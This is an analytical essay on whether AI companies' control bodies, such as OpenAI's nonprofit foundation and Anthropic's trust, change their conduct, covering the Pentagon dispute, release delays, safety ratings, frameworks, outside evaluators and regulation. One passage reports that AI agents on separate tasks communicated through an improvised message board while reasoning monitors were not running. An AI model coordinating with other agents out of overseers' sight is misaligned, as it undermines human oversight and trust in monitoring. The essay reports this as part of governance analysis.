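Carlsberg, Bosch and Zeiss show that a company can separate control from profit for generations and remain competitive. Investors buy shares in Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg knowing that they can't outvote the foundation that controls each company. AI developers can reasonably cite these companies against the claim that no serious investor will accept a separate body controlling the company.

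These companies' funding is a much poorer guide to the AI industry. Most were profitable before a foundation took over and could pay for growth out of earnings. Thomsen and colleagues warn that a foundation's reluctance to dilute its stake can make outside capital expensive. AI developers have needed outside investors from early on, although special voting shares let them raise money without reducing the controlling body's power.

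The timing of the handover also differs. Danish founders typically gave up control at the end of their careers, when their companies no longer depended on one person. OpenAI still depended heavily on its chief executive when the nonprofit's board dismissed him in 2023. Anthropic's plan is closer to the Danish pattern, since the trust's influence should grow as the founders leave.

In Denmark, founders most commonly create foundation-owned companies by giving a controlling stake to a family foundation when they retire. An American AI founder who did the same would be subject to the 20% limit.

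## Whether the structure changes what a company does

American tax law and the need for capital make a control body hard to set up, so a founder needs a good reason to want one. The obvious reason is that it might change how the company acts when profit and the public interest conflict. Researchers have only begun to check whether it does.

### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, made one of the few direct attempts to assess whether a company's structure changes what it does. Her report for the AI Now Institute, published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. The three structures differ, and OpenAI's has changed twice. Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary company, so it serves as a baseline. Lévesque concludes that all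 three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favour of financial interest.

Lévesque (2026), in *Guest Report on AI Corporate Structure and Mission Accountability*, attributes this to the companies' constant need for capital. Even Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Lévesque also expects stock market listings to increase this pressure, though she thinks they give shareholder activists and securities law more influence over the companies.

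Three companies are enough to support one of her conclusions, that structure alone doesn't force a company to live up to its mission, because a single company that had the structure and ignored its mission would prove it.

Showing that structure makes no difference is much harder. With only one company for each structure, anything else that sets Anthropic apart from Google, such as its age, customers or chief executive, could produce a difference in conduct or hide one. Anthropic might behave just like Google DeepMind and still be more careful than it would have been without its trust. OpenAI's changes of structure help a little, because they allow a comparison within one company, but OpenAI also grew enormously over the same years. Weiss declined to judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements by their results, arguing that two firms are too few for general conclusions even if all the necessary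 information were public.

Anyone judging the structure's effect also has to decide which conduct counts as evidence. A company that turns down revenue may be serving its mission or protecting its brand. If every costly decision can be explained as good marketing, no conduct could contradict the claim that financial interest prevails over mission.

Outside safety grades are a rough check on whether structure changes what a company does. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI, which is under full nonprofit control, did no better than Google DeepMind, a division of an ordinary company. Meta, also an ordinary company, rose from sixth place to fourth.

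Anthropic led by a single step on the grading scale, and part of that lead may come from counting structure itself in the grade. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) lists governance among the reasons for the lead, and a year earlier Future of Life Institute (2025) used company structure as a separate indicator. A fairer test would compare only conduct, such as how thoroughly each company tests a model before release.

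### The dispute with the Department of War

In early 2026 two PBCs gave opposite answers to the same customer, the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

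Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline of the dispute on a later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors who use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI also negotiated over safety limits, but signed a contract.

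Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in northern California found one to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

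Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

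The dispute shows that PBC status doesn't determine how a company will answer such a demand, since the law allowed one PBC to turn the department down and another to sign with it. The directors of an ordinary company could probably have refused too, on business grounds, though with a weaker defence if shareholders sued.

Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* goes further, calling the use of the form "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". One of its examples is xAI, which it describes as a PBC and criticises for building a polluting supercomputer near a mostly Black neighbourhood in Memphis. But the article cites Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, so it was published after xAI had given up its benefit corporation status, and the example can't show how companies behave while they have that status.

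Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with Lévesque's view that financial interest settles every conflict, though the $200 million contract equals only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation put more business at risk, but it came after the refusal. Holding back a leading model for several months could cost far more than the contract, and directors who gave up the contract might not accept that loss.

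Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study corporate law, think the companies' underlying structures explain their different answers. Their article *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company that exists to pursue a social mission, governed by a trust that takes no profit. OpenAI, since its restructuring, mainly generates income that its parent can spend on charity. OpenAI's directors can therefore present a military contract as money for medical research, while Anthropic's directors must defend the contract on its own merits.

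This is a plausible account of how directors might reason, but Eldar and Ørberg use it to explain only one pair of decisions. The two companies also have different chief executives and may not have received the same terms. The mission-only rule in OpenAI's agreement with California also limits the argument about charity. If the military contract counted as a safety or security matter, OpenAI's directors could not lawfully have considered the income from it.

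The different outcomes don't show what part the control bodies played. When Anthropic refused, its trust had not yet filled its fourth board seat, so the directors the trust had chosen could not have outvoted the others. Amodei had dealt with Hegseth himself, so if the trustees also opposed the terms, they had nobody to overrule. It has not been established whether they discussed the demand with him. Eldar and Ørberg argue from the trust's design and don't describe anything the trustees did.

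The evidence on OpenAI is no clearer. The directors who sit on both boards could have considered the contract in either role. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to reveal whether the Foundation's safety committee had reviewed the contract.

### Decisions about models

The founders justify these structures more as a way to hold back a dangerous model than as a way to refuse a customer. The only public account of a control body holding back a model is Zico Kolter's testimony that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee formally asked for two release delays. Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported this in their coverage of the trial. The length of the delays is not public, and because the company did not resist them, they don't show what would happen if it did. The 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman was a more forceful use of power, but it concerned a chief executive rather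 than the release of a model.

OpenAI's best-known acts of restraint came after that testimony. In August 2026 it slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly a first for a leading lab. In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the September delay to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. The Foundation's committee may have been involved, but an ordinary company with worried researchers could have made the same decision.

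In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to control them, Axios reported. Trustees might have welcomed the change whether they cared only about profit or only about the mission. A trustee who agreed with McDonnell and Rozenshtein that one cautious lab does little good by itself could reasonably conclude that Anthropic should remain among the leading labs.

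The public knows of no decision about a model by Anthropic's trust, only of its appointments of directors. The trustees may have stopped something in private. The trust may also have an effect without acting, if managers drop plans they expect its directors to reject. Or the trustees may have seen nothing to object to, or may not have been told about decisions they would have opposed.

Silence still tells us something, and more the longer it lasts. Suppose a vigilant control body would go a whole year without a publicly known intervention 80% of the time, while a passive one would always do so. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should put the chance of vigilance at 44% after one silent year. After three years, about as long as Anthropic's trust has existed, the figure is 34%:

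0.8³ / (0.8³ + 1) ≈ 0.34

The 80% is an invented figure. If interventions almost always stay private, three years of silence barely change the estimate.

Disclosure would be more useful than waiting longer. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish when and how its safety committee has required changes or delayed a model. Even a yearly count of reviews and delays, with the length of each delay, would help distinguish an active committee from one that approves whatever it receives.

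### The arguments for and against control bodies

Defenders care that directors who don't depend on shareholders can give up profit for safety in a crisis. Their case doesn't require a control body to make a company cautious every day, so a few uneventful years don't show that the structure has failed.

Critics reply that shareholders are only one source of pressure. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, cites Altman's return in 2023 as an example, since Microsoft was a supplier as well as an investor and OpenAI could not replace its staff. It asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders. It also applies the term "amoral drift" to OpenAI, which Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal limits.

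Drift is hard to catch because each step can look reasonable. OpenAI has dropped from its mission statement both the commitment to safety and a promise to be "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors, according to an article from The Fletcher School. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's safety rules have changed in a similar way. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower set of rules to comply with Californian and European law. The older rules provide for outside groups to test models, but the new ones provide only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The new rules also largely leave out models that the company uses internally. The older rules remain in force, but as of September 2026 OpenAI had not updated them since April 2025, so they did not mention the safety committee's power to stop a release.

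The Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies in general had weakened their safety commitments, Axios reported. A defender of control bodies could therefore argue that drift is not limited to companies that have them. OpenAI might have drifted further without the Foundation. But the Foundation and the trust were supposed to resist this kind of pressure, so the finding does little to show that they work.

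A control body also depends on managers for information, since it can't object to conduct it doesn't know about. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness named Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported.

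A board can miss a problem even when managers are honest. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May, before the Hugging Face attack, that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but nobody understood how serious this was. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' reasoning had not been running on those tests. Part-time directors would probably have done no better with the same facts.

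The power to delay a release can help the committee get information, because a company that wants a model approved has a reason to answer the committee's questions. This is a fair reply to the critics when a product is waiting for approval. It is weaker for internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began, because there may be no release to delay.

Critics also object that insiders choose the guardians. One remedy would be to let investors overrule the guardians, but Fried and Reiter think this may also make the guardians less effective on safety, Governance Intelligence reports. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that employees or AI safety organisations could choose some of the directors instead. That would bring in outsiders without bringing back the profit motive, though employees who own stock also have a financial interest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tried this.

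### Founders who choose both the structure and the conduct

Even if researchers found that labs with control bodies act more cautiously, the control bodies might not be the cause. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that OpenAI and Anthropic both chose unusual structures because of explicit concerns about safety, and people with those concerns would probably run a more cautious lab under any structure.

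An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison could be. Of 100 labs, 20 have cautious founders and 80 do not. Each lab must decide whether to delay a risky model, and the control bodies do not affect the decision.

| Founders | Chance of delaying the model | Labs with a control body | Labs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 15 | 5 |
| Others | 20% | 5 | 75 |
| Average rate of delay | | 50% | 22.5% |

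Labs with a control body delay the model more than twice as often as other labs, but only because cautious founders are more likely to set up such a body. The Pentagon dispute could have the same explanation. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build a company around their own view of safety, and they might have refused Hegseth's terms no matter who elected the board.

The OpenAI Foundation's control is partly free of this problem, because it probably survived due to legal pressure, not because OpenAI's leaders wanted it. Any restraint the Foundation now imposes on them is better evidence that structure matters than similar restraint at Anthropic, where the founders chose the trust. The missing details of Kolter's two delays would therefore be especially valuable. If the committee made managers wait when they wanted to release those models, the structure changed what the company did,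 but if they were already inclined to wait, it may have changed nothing.

Researchers could also look for companies whose leaders have changed while their structure has stayed the same. Anthropic will become one when enough of its founders have left that their special voting rights lapse. Its trust would then oversee managers who had not designed it and might not share its aims.

The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to copy Anthropic. If a trust makes a company more cautious, even founders with little interest in safety would run a safer lab after adopting one. But if the founders' convictions explain both the trust and the caution, founders without those convictions would adopt a trust and carry on as before. Cautious founders might still want a trust to protect against their successors or a change in their own views. Anthropic's trust has not yet had to provide that protection,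 because the founders are still in charge.

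## Whether the structures shape industry standards and AI policy

A founder with little interest in safety might still set up a control body if a law required one, or if ratings and public contracts rewarded it. So far, hardly any rules or ratings do this. Two other practices from the same companies, publishing safety policies and using outside evaluators, have spread faster, and safety policies are already part of the law in California and the European Union.

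### How safety ratings count structure

AI companies publish "frontier safety frameworks" that describe how they will find and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion gives credit for a governing body outside the board that oversees risk decisions. Anthropic scored 75% on it because of its trust. Google DeepMind scored 10% for a vague reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the other ten companies, including OpenAI, scored zero.

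The criterion makes up 2.5% of the total grade. Risk governance counts for a quarter of the total, oversight for a fifth of that quarter, and the outside body for half of oversight:

0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.025

Anthropic's 75% therefore added about 1.9 points to its overall score of 34%. OpenAI came second with 33%, so Anthropic would have lost first place without its trust. But a company could earn as many points by committing to outside audits, which carry the same weight and don't require anyone to give up a board seat.

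The grades depend on written roles in safety decisions, regardless of who controls the company. OpenAI scored zero even though a nonprofit appoints its whole board. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and OpenAI's describes its safety committee as part of the board, so the company instead scored 90% on a separate criterion for board committees. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90% on that criterion because its framework leaves final decisions to its board or a risk committee. Anthropic got credit for its trust's right to receive safety reports and be consulted on policy changes, not for the trust's power to elect directors.

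The Future of Life Institute has also used company structure as an indicator in its safety index, but it is one of 33, by Stelling and colleagues' count. Owners are unlikely to give up control of a board for such a small gain in either rating.

### What the laws regulate

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the way California implements its law will affect AI governance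 in the rest of the country and abroad.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code also calls on them to assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, but a committee of an ordinary company's board is enough.

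The main federal measures of 2026 rely on voluntary cooperation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in June and that Dario Amodei argued it should go further and make testing mandatory. Companies that signed the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

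None of these measures makes a developer's duties depend on who elects its directors. OpenAI and Meta have the same duties if they build similar models, although a nonprofit controls one and shareholders control the other.

Some scholars want the law to focus on companies instead of models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost weekly and that fixed thresholds soon go out of date. Many thresholds based on training missed the first "reasoning" models, even though these were among the most advanced. Ball would regulate the developer as a whole, including its research practices, internal processes and approach to security. An ordinary company could satisfy such rules as well as a PBC could.

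Some existing laws, such as the American tax limits on private foundations, depend on who controls a company, but for reasons unrelated to AI. The attorneys general could insist that OpenAI keep the body that controls it only because OpenAI began as a charity.

### Proposals to require or favour a structure

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, wrote *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025) while two state attorneys general were still reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. He objected to leaving such an important decision to two state officials. He thinks state attorneys general lack the resources and political will to hold large companies to their purposes, and that unclear state rules let big labs gamble on strained readings of the law. He proposed a federal charter for leading labs, under which a single authority such as Congress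 would approve each lab's structure and could pay for enforcement.

A federal charter would also give one government a great deal of power over the labs. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic suggests how a government might pressure a lab through its power to approve the lab's structure. The two state officials Frazier considered ill-equipped later preserved nonprofit control at OpenAI.

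Under Ball's plan, private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that choose to take part, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A certifier could favour companies with independent boards or trusts, so the plan could encourage such structures without requiring them.

A law that required every AI developer to become a PBC would be easier to write, because the form already exists, but it would change little, since shareholders would still choose the directors. A "golden share", which gives a government a veto over certain decisions, would transfer real power, but to politicians instead of trustees.

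| Proposal | What has become of it |
|---|---|
| Lighter regulation for companies with approved governance, or a ban on AI development by all others (McDonnell and Rozenshtein) | No known law |
| A safety committee on every AI startup's board (Fan and Nguyen) | No known law; Stelling and colleagues found board-level risk oversight in 3 of 12 frameworks |
| A federal charter for leading labs (Frazier) | No known law |
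| Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits (Ball) | No known federal law |
| A golden share for the government | The US government took one in the steelmaker U.S. Steel in 2025; no known case at an American AI developer |
| A nonprofit that appoints the board, and a majority of independent directors | In force at OpenAI through its agreement with California |

### Safety frameworks and outside evaluators

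Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the same month it publicly explained its trust. Other developers therefore had as much time to copy the trust as the framework.

The framework spread quickly, but no other developer appears to have copied the trust. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 had done so, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all ordinary companies. Six others had not, including Inflection AI, which had started as a PBC, so a public mission in a company's charter did not guarantee that it would publish a framework. In 2025 frameworks became part of California law and of the EU's code of practice, so after about two years one company's voluntary policy had become a legal duty for its competitors.

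Many of the frameworks are weak. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Some companies have also weakened their promises. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August the company said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of what it publishes. Frameworks may have spread partly because a company can publish one without promising much. This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, and it could happen with a control body too.

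Outside evaluators began working inside the labs much more recently. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities and, as a first step, for every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to it as well, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026).

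On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

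OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. That is more evaluators than Anthropic had given employee-like access, but each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

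Such control can keep a lot of information from the public. In November, METR published its first assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers how much was missing.

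| | Control body | Safety framework | Evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known adopters | OpenAI and Anthropic | 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Time for a second company to follow | About four years | A few months | About one month |
| Who has to agree | Owners or investors | Managers | Managers and the evaluator |
| What outsiders can check | The charter and appointments, but few decisions | The published text | Published findings and notes on what the company removed |
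| Legal position | No general requirement | Required in California; part of the EU's code | No known requirement; a related pledge in the White House Accord |

Only two companies are known to have embedded evaluators, and both also have control bodies. The argument that embedded evaluators spread more easily rests on speed and on the fact that companies without control bodies have already accepted a looser form of outside review. In early 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR trial, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

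### Why these practices are easier to copy

The main difference is that neither practice changes who owns or controls the company. Meta's managers can write a safety framework or give evaluators access, but Mark Zuckerberg would have to give up voting control to create a trust that elects most of the board. Managers can also reverse a voluntary practice if it goes badly, which makes it easier to try but less reliable than a control body that is hard to remove.

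Outsiders can check both practices to some extent. Anyone can compare two published frameworks, and evaluators can complain in public if a company withholds information. The practices are also easier to write into law, because a regulator can tell whether a company has published a framework or admitted an evaluator. A law could require a company to set up a trust, but it would be much harder to require that its trustees know enough and are willing to act.

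Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older ways of keeping decisions in check, from football referees to the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They recommend that AI labs start by publishing who can stop a risky decision, then give an outsider a contractual power to stop one, and finally get the arrangement written into law. Safety frameworks fit this pattern, having moved from company policy to statute. But people remember the practices that survived, so we can't tell from these fifty cases how many similar first steps failed.

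*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for why companies copy one another. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is his own account of his company's influence, and it doesn't explain why the trust has had so little effect on competitors since 2023. Perhaps few recruits mention the trust, or rivals hear about it but their owners don't want to give up power.

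Control bodies could still influence the industry indirectly if they help companies start practices that others copy. Anthropic and OpenAI were early to publish safety frameworks and the first to announce evaluators with this kind of access. But Anthropic's trust did not elect a majority of directors in 2023, so it could not have forced the company to write its framework.

### Whether structure can replace regulation

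One argument for relying on company structure is that regulators act slowly and know less than the companies they supervise. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A well-informed board can stop a dangerous project immediately, even if no law covers the danger.

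Government testing has a related weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. The institute still thinks a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading labs to assess.

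A bigger problem is that company structures restrain only the companies that adopt them. Suppose five labs each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If control bodies removed all the risk at two labs, it would fall to 5.9%. A rule that halved the risk at all five labs would bring it down to 4.9%, and the two measures together would bring it down to 3%. These figures are invented, but they show how a partly effective rule for every lab can reduce the risk more than a perfect structure at two.

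Amodei accepts this argument even though a trust elects most of his board. He wrote in November 2026 that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants Congress to require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a leading model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
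- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with government power to block a release or internal training
- outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee
- a speed limit that keeps AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement
- limits on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry

None of the five concerns who elects a company's directors. Amodei wants to make Anthropic's use of evaluators a rule for everyone, but he doesn't ask Congress to require a trust like Anthropic's. He also wants the government to be able to block training inside a company, one of the extreme decisions for which Anthropic's founders created the trust. The trust could work perfectly at Anthropic and still have no power over OpenAI or Google, so wanting the government to have this power doesn't mean he considers the trust a failure.

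Amodei's proposed speed limit gives a rough idea of how much restraint he thinks one company can exercise on its own. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it help improve future models. For the whole industry, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long, though only for significantly more capable models. If competition explains the difference, a trust can do little about it, because replacing Anthropic's directors would not slow its rivals.

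Amodei also has a commercial interest in these rules. Anthropic already follows early versions of several of them, so complying might cost its competitors more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. The proposals would still give public officials new power over Anthropic.

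### Using structure and law together

Legal and structural safeguards each have gaps that the other could fill. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own safety framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Directors who don't depend on shareholders have less reason to weaken those promises, so it matters more who chooses them. Anthropic's record is not reassuring, because in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training, more than two years after its trust was created. Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining the change at length, which xAI had not done.

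Outside evaluators could also report directly to the trustees, who can replace directors but depend on managers for information. The trustees would then have an independent account of the risks and the power to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything themselves. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's public report to keep it from other developers, but that reason does not apply to its own trustees.

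### Whether voluntary measures delay regulation

Some critics worry that voluntary safeguards make lawmakers less willing to act. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges considers the comparison with bank supervision so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Anthropic's announcement a month later didn't answer this objection, because evaluators still had no power to stop a model. The objection applies less to Anthropic's trust, which has legal power over the board, although the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

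The comparison with banking works better as a description of how regulation can develop. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and later became law. Safety frameworks followed a similar path in California and Europe, so voluntary measures do not always prevent binding ones. But voluntary measures can still influence what lawmakers require. SB 53, for example, leaves much of a framework's content to the developer, as the voluntary promises did.

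Politics explains the delay in federal AI regulation better than company structure does. Stanton attributes the delay to Republicans following Trump's opposition to regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have also had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Better evidence that company structure causes delay would be lawmakers opposing a binding rule on the ground that AI companies already have trusts or evaluators.
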